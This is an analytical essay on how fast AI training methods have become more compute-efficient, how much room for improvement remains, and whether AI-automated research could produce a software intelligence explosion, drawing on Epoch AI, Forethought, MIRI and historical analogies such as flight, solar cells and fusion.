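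## How fast AI software has become more efficient and how much room is left

Training now takes far less computation to reach the same performance, even if it has not become much more sample-efficient. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured this gain in algorithmic efficiency, using the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, as a fixed target. They rebuilt 15 popular networks and found that by 2019 matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

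Estimates of how fast AI software has become more efficient depend on the performance target used. As Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out, old methods can reach an easy target with some extra compute, which makes new methods look unimportant. A hard target makes new methods look more important, because an old method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it.

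### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been scored on how well they predicted the same standard texts. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and training tokens both become more useful by a fixed percentage every year. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two improvements combine as

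1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

where T_C, T_N and T_D are the times in which the efficiency of compute, parameters and data doubles. If parameters and data each doubled in efficiency every 16 months, compute would do so every 8 months, which is about the rate the fit gave. The compute needed for a given performance therefore fell about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3.

A later study works from benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

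capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

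e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The plausible range runs from 1 to 50, mainly because estimates of k differ across the three generations. Llama 2 implies a fourfold fall each year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. If extra compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the progress.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Unlike the 2024 study, it includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

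Anson Ho, who co-wrote the two earlier studies, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His estimate also counts post-training. The last column of the table applies each rate for two years to a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Range | Time to halve | Compute needed two years later |
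|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | 8 months | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 3.6 months | 10^24 FLOP |
| Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | not given | 2 to 3 months | 3 × 10^22 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP |

The high figures for catching up are partly due to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a better one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. That is a 33-fold reduction, but distillation can't produce the first model of a given ability. Developers may also have trained newer models with the benchmarks in mind, which would make their methods look better than they are. MIRI's range is therefore better evidence of how soon competitors can copy a leading model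 than of how quickly the leaders' own methods improve.

The lower estimates have problems too. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. According to Anson Ho, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower because of this. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a gain of several-fold a year is likely, since quite different approaches give estimates in that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also lists a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a study that inferred about threefold from the falling prices of open models.

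### Gains that appear only at large scale

A tenfold gain every year would have made methods a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' designs don't look that different. If the gains came from a steady supply of new ideas, they could continue after computing power stopped growing, but not if they depended on larger training runs.

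Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only a factor of 7.9, because some of them solve the same problem.

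To explain the rest of the gain, the researchers compared designs at several sizes. Before 2017, most language models used a type of network called an LSTM. The Transformer, which replaced it, had an advantage that grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. The Chinchilla formula, which corrected an earlier rule that had led developers to make models too large for their data, adds a further factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to a factor of 3,360, about a sixth of what the researchers set out to explain. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla formula account for 88% of that total.

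If an old idea becomes more valuable as training runs grow, efficiency can seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. Measured against LSTMs, a series of identical Transformers trained with ever more compute improves by 63% a year. Measured against slightly simpler Transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage and doesn't improve at all. Compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so the 63% implies

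advantage ∝ compute^0.35

since 4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.63. Every tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's lead over the LSTM about 2.2 times as large. A developer whose compute stopped growing would get no more of this kind of gain.

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing power might also slow improvements in methods considerably. However, the largest Transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that they extrapolate the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning of LSTMs might reveal a smaller gap between LSTMs and Transformers.

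The explanation fits more recent progress less well. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote, though training compute grew little. In an assessment of Anthropic quoted in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's acceleration in late 2025. Most of METR's evidence is redacted, but if its conclusion is right, something else must have improved.

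Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought accepts that some gains depend on scale but thinks the resulting error is small in practice. In Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI companies probably compare their methods with those of a year earlier, not with LSTMs. Those earlier methods already include the Transformer, so its growing advantage over LSTMs doesn't affect the comparison.

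He illustrates what remains with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it instead used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, the gain without any growth in compute would be 2.5-fold.

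Going from 3.3 to 2.5 would lower the growth rate by about a quarter, because growth rates depend on logarithms and log 2.5 is only 76% of log 3.3. Any estimate of the returns to research, meaning how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, would fall by the same proportion. Since the numbers are invented, the real correction could be larger or smaller. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle its size.

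### How much came from better data

Measures of algorithmic efficiency usually count gains from better training data as gains from better methods. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounted for most of the measured progress, although he saw signs that new designs and training methods had begun to contribute more. Patel and Han tested this idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

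The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select the most useful text. Switching to the new text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching to the new recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

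As in the experiments with older components, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but the two changes together improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Better text and better recipes must partly substitute for each other, so there is no unique way to divide the gain between them.

This result may be consistent with that of Gundlach and colleagues, who credit two changes in design and scaling. Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, and the earlier experiments didn't vary the training text. Both studies find that the many small changes to models since then have added little efficiency at small scale. Patel and Han suggest that those changes mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from failing, a benefit that a small experiment can't detect.

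The choice of training data may matter less at the scale of leading models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text takes up room that better text could use, whereas a large model has room for nearly all of it. The benchmarks also favour training on text like ordinary web articles, and a programming test might have favoured other collections. So the finding is good evidence about small models but only suggestive about large ones.

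If most of the gains came from data, they may be harder to repeat, because nearly all these collections are selections from the same archive of the web. Filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only so much, after which developers would depend on new sources or model-generated text, neither of which Patel and Han tested. On the other hand, finding a better filter is mostly a matter of trying many, which AI researchers could do quickly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow rapid AI-driven progress but not stop it.

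### Where thirteen orders of magnitude come from

The best-known estimate of how much further efficiency could rise comes from the Forethought note in which Davidson and colleagues also calculated the limits of chips. They think better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching a physical limit. They get this figure by adding the gap between a future AI model and a person, which they put at 5 orders of magnitude, to the gap between a person and the best possible learner, which they put at 4 to 12.

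The 5 orders come from comparing 10^29 FLOP with the 10^24 of a person's lifetime learning. The larger number was a projection. In February 2025 they assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. With Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, the gap is

log₁₀(5 × 10^26 / 10^24) ≈ 2.7

| Training compute | Basis | Gap to a person's 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | largest published estimate, Grok 4 | 2.7 orders |
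| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | what OpenAI's Abilene site could train in 2026 | 3.6 orders |
| 10^28 FLOP | Forethought's assumption in August 2025 | 4 orders |
| 10^29 FLOP | Forethought's assumption in February 2025 | 5 orders |

A run of 10^29 FLOP would take 25 times what the Abilene site could manage, so the GPT-6 that OpenAI released in September 2026 can hardly have used that much. But the estimate of 2.7 orders of magnitude may be too low, because it assumes that the model is as capable as a person. If Grok 4 falls short of that, its methods would need more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP to match a person, and the gap is larger. The estimate is also uncertain by about two orders of magnitude in each direction, because the amount of computation the brain does is equally uncertain. The more compute AI turns out to need, the larger the estimated headroom, so a large estimate is partly a sign that human-level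 AI is hard to reach.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, revised the total six months later. They start from AI that can fully automate AI research, which they assume takes 10^28 FLOP to train. They put the gap between this AI and a person at 2 to 6 orders, and the room beyond a person at 4 to 10. The total is 6 to 16 orders, with a median of 11. They also list the improvements they think are possible on human learning:

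| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
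| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Faster communication between minds | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | about 4 to 14 |

Some of these have a clear basis. An expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused study, while a machine can spend 24, which gives the factor of 3 for relevant material. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts itself using only what happens nearby, whereas the software that trains a neural network can adjust every parameter based on the final error. An artificial network can also use the same parameters in many places, which a brain can't do. But Davidson and Houlden say most of the numbers are guesses.

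They reduced the top of the range from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 because it seemed extreme and they might have counted some gains twice. Experiments on past progress give a rough idea of how much double counting could matter. In both cases where researchers measured improvements separately and then together, the combined gain was about 70% of the sum of the separate gains on a logarithmic scale (7.9-fold against 21.7-fold, and 15-fold against 44-fold). Applying the same discount to the full range of 4 to 14 lowers both ends, leaving about 3 to 10. Nobody knows whether the discount holds for improvements that don't yet exist.

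Davidson and Houlden interpret the range as how much more capable AI could become with the same compute. It can't be how much less compute someone could use to train such an AI, because sixteen orders of magnitude less would be 10^12 FLOP, which one of the Abilene chips performs in less than a millisecond. Even on their interpretation, the gains would far exceed past gains. The 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 is 4.3 orders, and Davidson and Houlden found no measured gain much larger than two orders in three years.

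### Does the brain have too little data for its size?

The largest item on the list, up to 5 orders of magnitude, comes from applying the Chinchilla formula to the brain. Under that formula, a network should be trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and count one data point for each second of a 30-year life, or 10^9 in all. By that standard, the brain should have had 2 × 10^15 data points, two million times as many. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for them that a smaller network with more data could reach the same loss with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

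Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants (A = 406.4 and B = 410.7) give almost the same result. For a network with the brain's size and data, the two terms of the formula above the minimum loss are

406.4/(10^14)^0.34 ≈ 0.007 and 410.7/(10^9)^0.28 ≈ 1.24

Nearly all the avoidable loss comes from a lack of data. The network that reaches the same total loss with the least compute has about 250 million parameters and learns from about 8 billion tokens. Its parameters times tokens equal 2.1 × 10^18, which is lower than the brain's 10^23 by a factor of 47,000, or 4.7 orders of magnitude.

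Taken literally, this means a person has learned no more than a 250-million-parameter network. Training one takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly as much as Patel and Han's largest test runs used. No network of that size can do a person's work. The formula evidently doesn't describe how brains learn, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best ratio of data to size may be completely different for a brain.

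People's sample efficiency also reduces the possible saving. If the 100,000-fold gap in text between people and leading models means that a brain learns 100,000 times as much from each data point, its 10^9 data points are equivalent to 10^14 tokens. The brain is then much less short of data, and the same calculation gives a saving of about eightfold instead of 47,000-fold.

Counting one data point per second is also arbitrary. If each of the 2.4 × 10^15 bits that a child's eyes send to the brain in 12 years counted as a data point, the brain would have more data than the formula recommends, and there would be no saving.

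A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. People don't live long enough to learn from thousands of years of experience, so evolution may have favoured large brains that learn quickly over smaller ones that would use less computation but take longer to learn. Machines, however, can pool the experience of many copies. At the standard ratio of data to parameters, the best use of 10^24 FLOP is to train a network of about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion data points. At one data point per second, that is 1,800 human lifetimes of learning. Saving computation would therefore require much more experience, which for some subjects may be harder to obtain than chips.

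If the brain's shortage of data adds at most one order of magnitude, the other six items in the list still add up to about 3 to 9 orders. Together with the 2.7 orders between Grok 4 and a person, that would give software roughly 6 to 13 orders of magnitude of room to improve. Only the 2.7 comes from comparing estimates of what a real model and a real brain use. The rest depends mostly on how much better than a person a learner could be, which no one can measure yet because no such learner has been built.

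## Whether room for improvement predicts the pace of improvement

Six or more orders of magnitude of room would let AI software improve for a long time, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast it will improve. Other things existed in nature long before engineers could build them. In some cases, machines outperformed their natural counterparts within a few years of the first success. In one, machines still haven't produced anything useful.

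### Flight, sunlight and fusion

People had always watched birds, but the Wright brothers made the first controlled, powered aeroplane flight only in December 1903. Aeroplanes then improved quickly. By 1911 they flew faster than the common swift, which has the fastest confirmed level flight of any bird, at about 70 mph. By 1923 they were faster than a diving peregrine falcon, which reaches about 240 mph.

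AI Impacts compared albatrosses and monarch butterflies with nine flying machines and found that both animals used energy more efficiently than any of the machines. Engineers have left much of this room for improvement unused for more than a century, probably because fuel was affordable and customers wanted speed and cargo space. Machines may likewise surpass people at many tasks without ever becoming as energy-efficient as a brain.

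Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* applies this history to AI. He argued that birds, like brains, were complicated, efficient and poorly understood, yet engineers didn't have to understand them fully to build planes. They needed an engine with enough power for its weight, and then some years of tinkering. He suggested that computing power might play the role in AI that engine power played in flight.

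But the engine was not enough by itself. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine with several times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' 12-horsepower one, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. The Wrights had spent years learning how to balance and steer, using gliders and a wind tunnel. On Erdil's estimate of the brain's computation, AI developers have had enough computing power since about 2023, but they may still lack something like the Wrights' controls.

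In 1883 Charles Fritts built a selenium solar cell that converted about 1% of sunlight into electricity, roughly the share that crops store. Bell Labs reached about 6% with silicon in 1954, and ordinary panels now exceed 20%. But solar panels supplied less than 1% of the world's electricity until about 2015, because they had been too expensive. Engineers matched the leaf's efficiency more than a century before solar power mattered much to the economy. They still can't make a cheap device that does everything a leaf does, such as storing the energy as sugar and growing by itself.

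The Sun shows that fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, can release enormous amounts of energy. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that fusion powers the stars, and the United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952, but no power station runs on fusion. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

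Fusion research even had a smooth upward trend. The standard measure of performance combines the fuel's temperature and density with how long it holds its heat. It rose roughly ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the 1990s, then hardly moved for over two decades. Going further required a much larger machine, ITER, which its partners agreed to build in 2006 and are still building.

The Sun is a poor guide for engineers building fusion reactors because it relies on its size. Its core produces only a few hundred watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap, and its gravity holds the hot gas together. A reactor is too small to get by on so little power per cubic metre or to use gravity in this way, so it needs temperatures several times higher than those in the Sun's core. The brain is a much more encouraging example because, like a bird, it works at a scale that engineers can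 build at.

Early aeroplanes and solar cells were useful even while they performed poorly. Satellites used solar cells from 1958, when hardly anyone else could afford them. A fusion reactor that consumes more power than it produces has no net power to sell, and each improved version can cost billions. AI is more like solar power, since companies already earn large revenues from systems that are less capable than people. These differences explain the pace of progress better than the room for improvement does, because fusion had plenty of room throughout.

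### A model that links the ceiling to the pace

Forethought's researchers have tried to connect room and pace mathematically. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Davidson and Houlden then added a ceiling. Their starting point is

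growth of software efficiency = r × growth of cumulative research effort

where r is the returns to research. While people do the research, effort can grow only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it all, better software also means more researchers, because the same chips can run more copies.

Suppose r is 1.2, so that efficiency doubles 1.2 times when cumulative research doubles. The AI workforce then grows by a factor of 2^1.2, or 2.3. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but 2.3 times as many researchers finish it in 2/2.3, or 87%, of the time. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.74-fold and the next doubling takes 15% longer. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Limited computing power for experiments and duplicated effort make both the acceleration and the slowdown more gradual.

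Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount each time efficiency doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. If N doublings remain and r starts at r₀, it reaches 1 after

N × (1 − 1/r₀)

doublings. Their median for r₀ is 1.2, which makes the expression N/6. A ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away leaves 36.5 doublings, so progress accelerates for about six of them, a 68-fold gain in efficiency. It accelerates for about three doublings if the ceiling is 6 orders away and about nine if it is 16 orders away. (Their program counts four doublings for each order of magnitude, not 3.3, which would lengthen each of these phases by a fifth.)

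For several starting values of r, the table shows how much efficiency improves before progress starts to slow, and the peak pace as a multiple of the starting pace. All rows use the model's median for duplication and compute limits.

| Starting r | Ceiling 6 orders away | Ceiling 11 orders away | Ceiling 16 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | slows from the start | slows from the start | slows from the start |
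| 1.2 | 1.0 order, 1.08 times | 1.8 orders, 1.14 times | 2.7 orders, 1.20 times |
| 3.6 | 4.3 orders, 5 times | 7.9 orders, 17 times | 11.6 orders, about 60 times |

If r starts below 1, extra room doesn't produce acceleration. If r starts at 1.2, ten more orders of magnitude of room raise the peak pace only from 1.08 to 1.20 times the starting pace. Room makes a large difference only when r is high.

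Most of the speed in the median case comes from a jump at the start, when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they estimate that software would improve only about eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32, because computing power for experiments would not increase. They chose this figure to be cautious, since one of their calculations gives a factor of 15 and surveys of AI researchers give 10 to 28.

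On their assumptions, software had been doubling in usefulness every three months, and the jump would cut the doubling time to 11 days. With the median values, the model gives about 24 doublings in the first year, which would take six years at the usual four a year. Since they credit software with half of past AI progress, this equals three years of overall AI progress. The acceleration lasts only about two months. The first year brings about 17 doublings if the ceiling is 6 orders of magnitude away, and about 28 if it is 16.

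Across the full range of inputs, Davidson and Houlden find a probability of about 60% that at least three years of progress would happen in one year, and about 20% that at least ten years would. They warn that r could easily fall much faster or much more slowly than they assume, which would greatly affect the result. If r stayed at 1.2 all the way to a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, software in their model would reach it in about eight months. Nobody has measured how returns change near a ceiling, because AI software has never been close to one.

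Such a rapid rise also requires each round of improvement to take less and less time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can't grow towards infinity at a fixed date unless the length of a round approaches zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, though developers might shorten this by improving an existing model or by training more efficiently. Davidson and Houlden's results barely changed when they devoted some of the modelled gains to faster training, but their calculation assumes that training can keep getting shorter.

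### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency triples in a year while cumulative effort also triples, r is 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

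*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a lower figure, 1.07, for efficiency alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the returns at about 1, because it estimates that software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The table also includes Epoch AI's results for older kinds of software, as Davidson and Houlden report them.

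| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic puzzle | 1.6 |
| AI software, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| AI software, efficiency only, Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) |
| AI software, Cunningham and colleagues | about 1 |

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for r involves a good deal of judgement. They start with 1.4 for image recognition and double it, because training gains also produce more capable models. Adding improvements made after the main training run brings it to about 4. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would not grow, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines to find new methods on, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time. Without the two upward adjustments, the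 first two reductions alone would bring 1.4 down to about 0.6. Whether r is above 1 therefore depends on how much a more capable AI researcher adds compared with more copies of the old one.

Tadepalli's model treats these as separate requirements. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year students could replace an outstanding AI researcher, which he finds implausible. In his model, efficiency determines how much work AI can do on the tasks it has mastered, while capability determines how many tasks it can do at all. Tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited computing power raises research output by at most a factor of

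(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With his value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks can raise output up to sixfold, and automating 90% can raise it up to about 370-fold.

Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the returns exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, based on the growth of METR's time horizons, so efficiency is more likely to fall short. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. That share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of efficiency progress differ so widely that the 49% figure mainly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

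Experiments may also need more computing power as models grow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can instead learn enough from small experiments, this obstacle mostly disappears.

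### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but no system can yet design and build its successor by itself. The company's index of research automation has since risen quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

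Other evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to try next in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

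None of these figures directly measures how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself. A company might hand over the easiest quarter of its work to AI while progress still depends on the rest. If 26% of tasks in Tadepalli's model were automated, unlimited computing power would raise research output by at most a factor of about 2.2. His tasks are not the same as Anthropic's units of work, so this only illustrates how automating a large share of work can have a modest effect.

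Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback more directly. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

returns to research × research gained from better AI × better AI gained from efficiency > 1

They put the first factor at 1. For the last factor, they estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

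Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's engineers went from little or no proven benefit from AI to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity. That is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which makes the feedback a little more than half as strong as it would need to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also covers only human work, and AI research also depends on computing power.

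Naam (2026) concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With the other values unchanged, the formula gives the same range if we assume AI made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. Technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, so this assumption is not extreme. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies.

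These calculations average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, likewise think that AI systems have not yet reached the threshold, but that newer ones are probably getting close.

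A visible speed-up would not show that improvements in AI had begun to amplify one another. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without such amplification, and amplification can begin before progress looks any faster. Cunningham and colleagues also expect temporary growth spurts, because AI will be better at some parts of the research than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls to 50.5% of the original amount, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles.

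Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs a chip's calculations already reaches 50% of the chip's top speed, it can get at most twice as fast. Room to improve other parts by orders of magnitude doesn't help until AI can work on them. AI will probably make the fastest gains where software can check the results with little computing power, and slower gains on new network designs, which take large training runs to test.

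### Opposite conclusions from the data gap

Achieving most of the remaining improvement might require an idea that nobody has had yet. People learn from a tiny fraction of the text that language models use, and equally well-informed writers have drawn opposite conclusions from this gap about how soon human-level AI will arrive.

Byrnes takes the gap as evidence that a far more efficient learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he predicts that language models won't lead to human-level AI and that a more brain-like method eventually will. He guesses that once that method shows any impressive results, superhuman AI might take no more than about 30 person-years of further research. Developers would already have far more computing power than the method needed, so progress could be extremely sudden.

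Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same gap and concludes that human-level AI is not close. Bouchard argues that learning from few examples is a central part of intelligence and that nobody knows how to give machines this ability, so rising test scores are of little use in predicting when they will have it.

A third position is that more computing power will make up for the difference. Amodei has long argued that the amounts of computing power and data, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scales, matter much more than clever methods, a view he calls the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis. A model trained broadly enough could learn new tasks quickly even if its training was wasteful, much as people learn quickly even though the evolution that produced them was wasteful.

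Each conclusion depends on a premise that the gap doesn't supply. Byrnes is right that the brain shows such an algorithm to be possible, but his forecast also requires researchers to find it and make it work quickly. Bouchard's argument is strong against anyone who treats the missing ability as a matter of routine engineering. It is weaker as a forecast, because a method nobody knows today could be found next year. Her conclusion also assumes that machines can't do most human work without learning as people do, but aeroplanes outdo birds at many things without matching their efficiency.

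The case for relying on more computing power has the best record so far, since models have kept improving while their training remained inefficient. But even with unlimited computing power, present methods would fall far short of closing the gap. The case therefore depends on computing power making the gap matter less, for example by letting models practise in advance nearly everything that people learn on the job. That may work for programming, where practice is quick, but fail for occupations in which every attempt takes months.

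### Researchers looking for other ways to learn

Several prominent researchers have left large AI companies to look for different methods, including Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024. In his interview with Patel, he divided recent AI history into an "age of research" from 2012 to 2020 and an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025. He thought the field was returning to research, but with much larger computers. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

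LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, where he wants AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of human text. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research he found hard to do there. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up named for the comparison with birds, raised $180 million the same month to find ways to train models on far less data.

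These researchers know the present methods well, so their departures are some evidence that those methods have important limits. But they are not a representative sample, because researchers who think the present methods will be enough have good reasons to stay with employers that have the chips. The founders also disagree about what is missing. LeCun wants models that predict the physical world, while Silver emphasises learning by trial and error. Investors are willing to fund several different searches, which makes a discovery more likely, but by an unknown amount.

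### Forecasting when an idea is missing

The record of failed searches doesn't help much in predicting the pace of improvement either. Suppose the current search for methods that learn from less data began in 2012, and each year brings the same chance of finding one that closes the gap. The table compares three possible values of that chance.

| Chance of discovery each year | Chance of finding nothing in the past 14 years | Chance of discovery in the next 5 years |
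|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 5% |
| 5% | 49% | 23% |
| 10% | 23% | 41% |

Fourteen years without success favour the lowest value over the highest by less than four to one. This evidence is too weak to overturn a reasonable opinion either way, yet the two values give forecasts for the next five years that differ eightfold. The true chance has probably also risen, because far more people and computing power are now involved.

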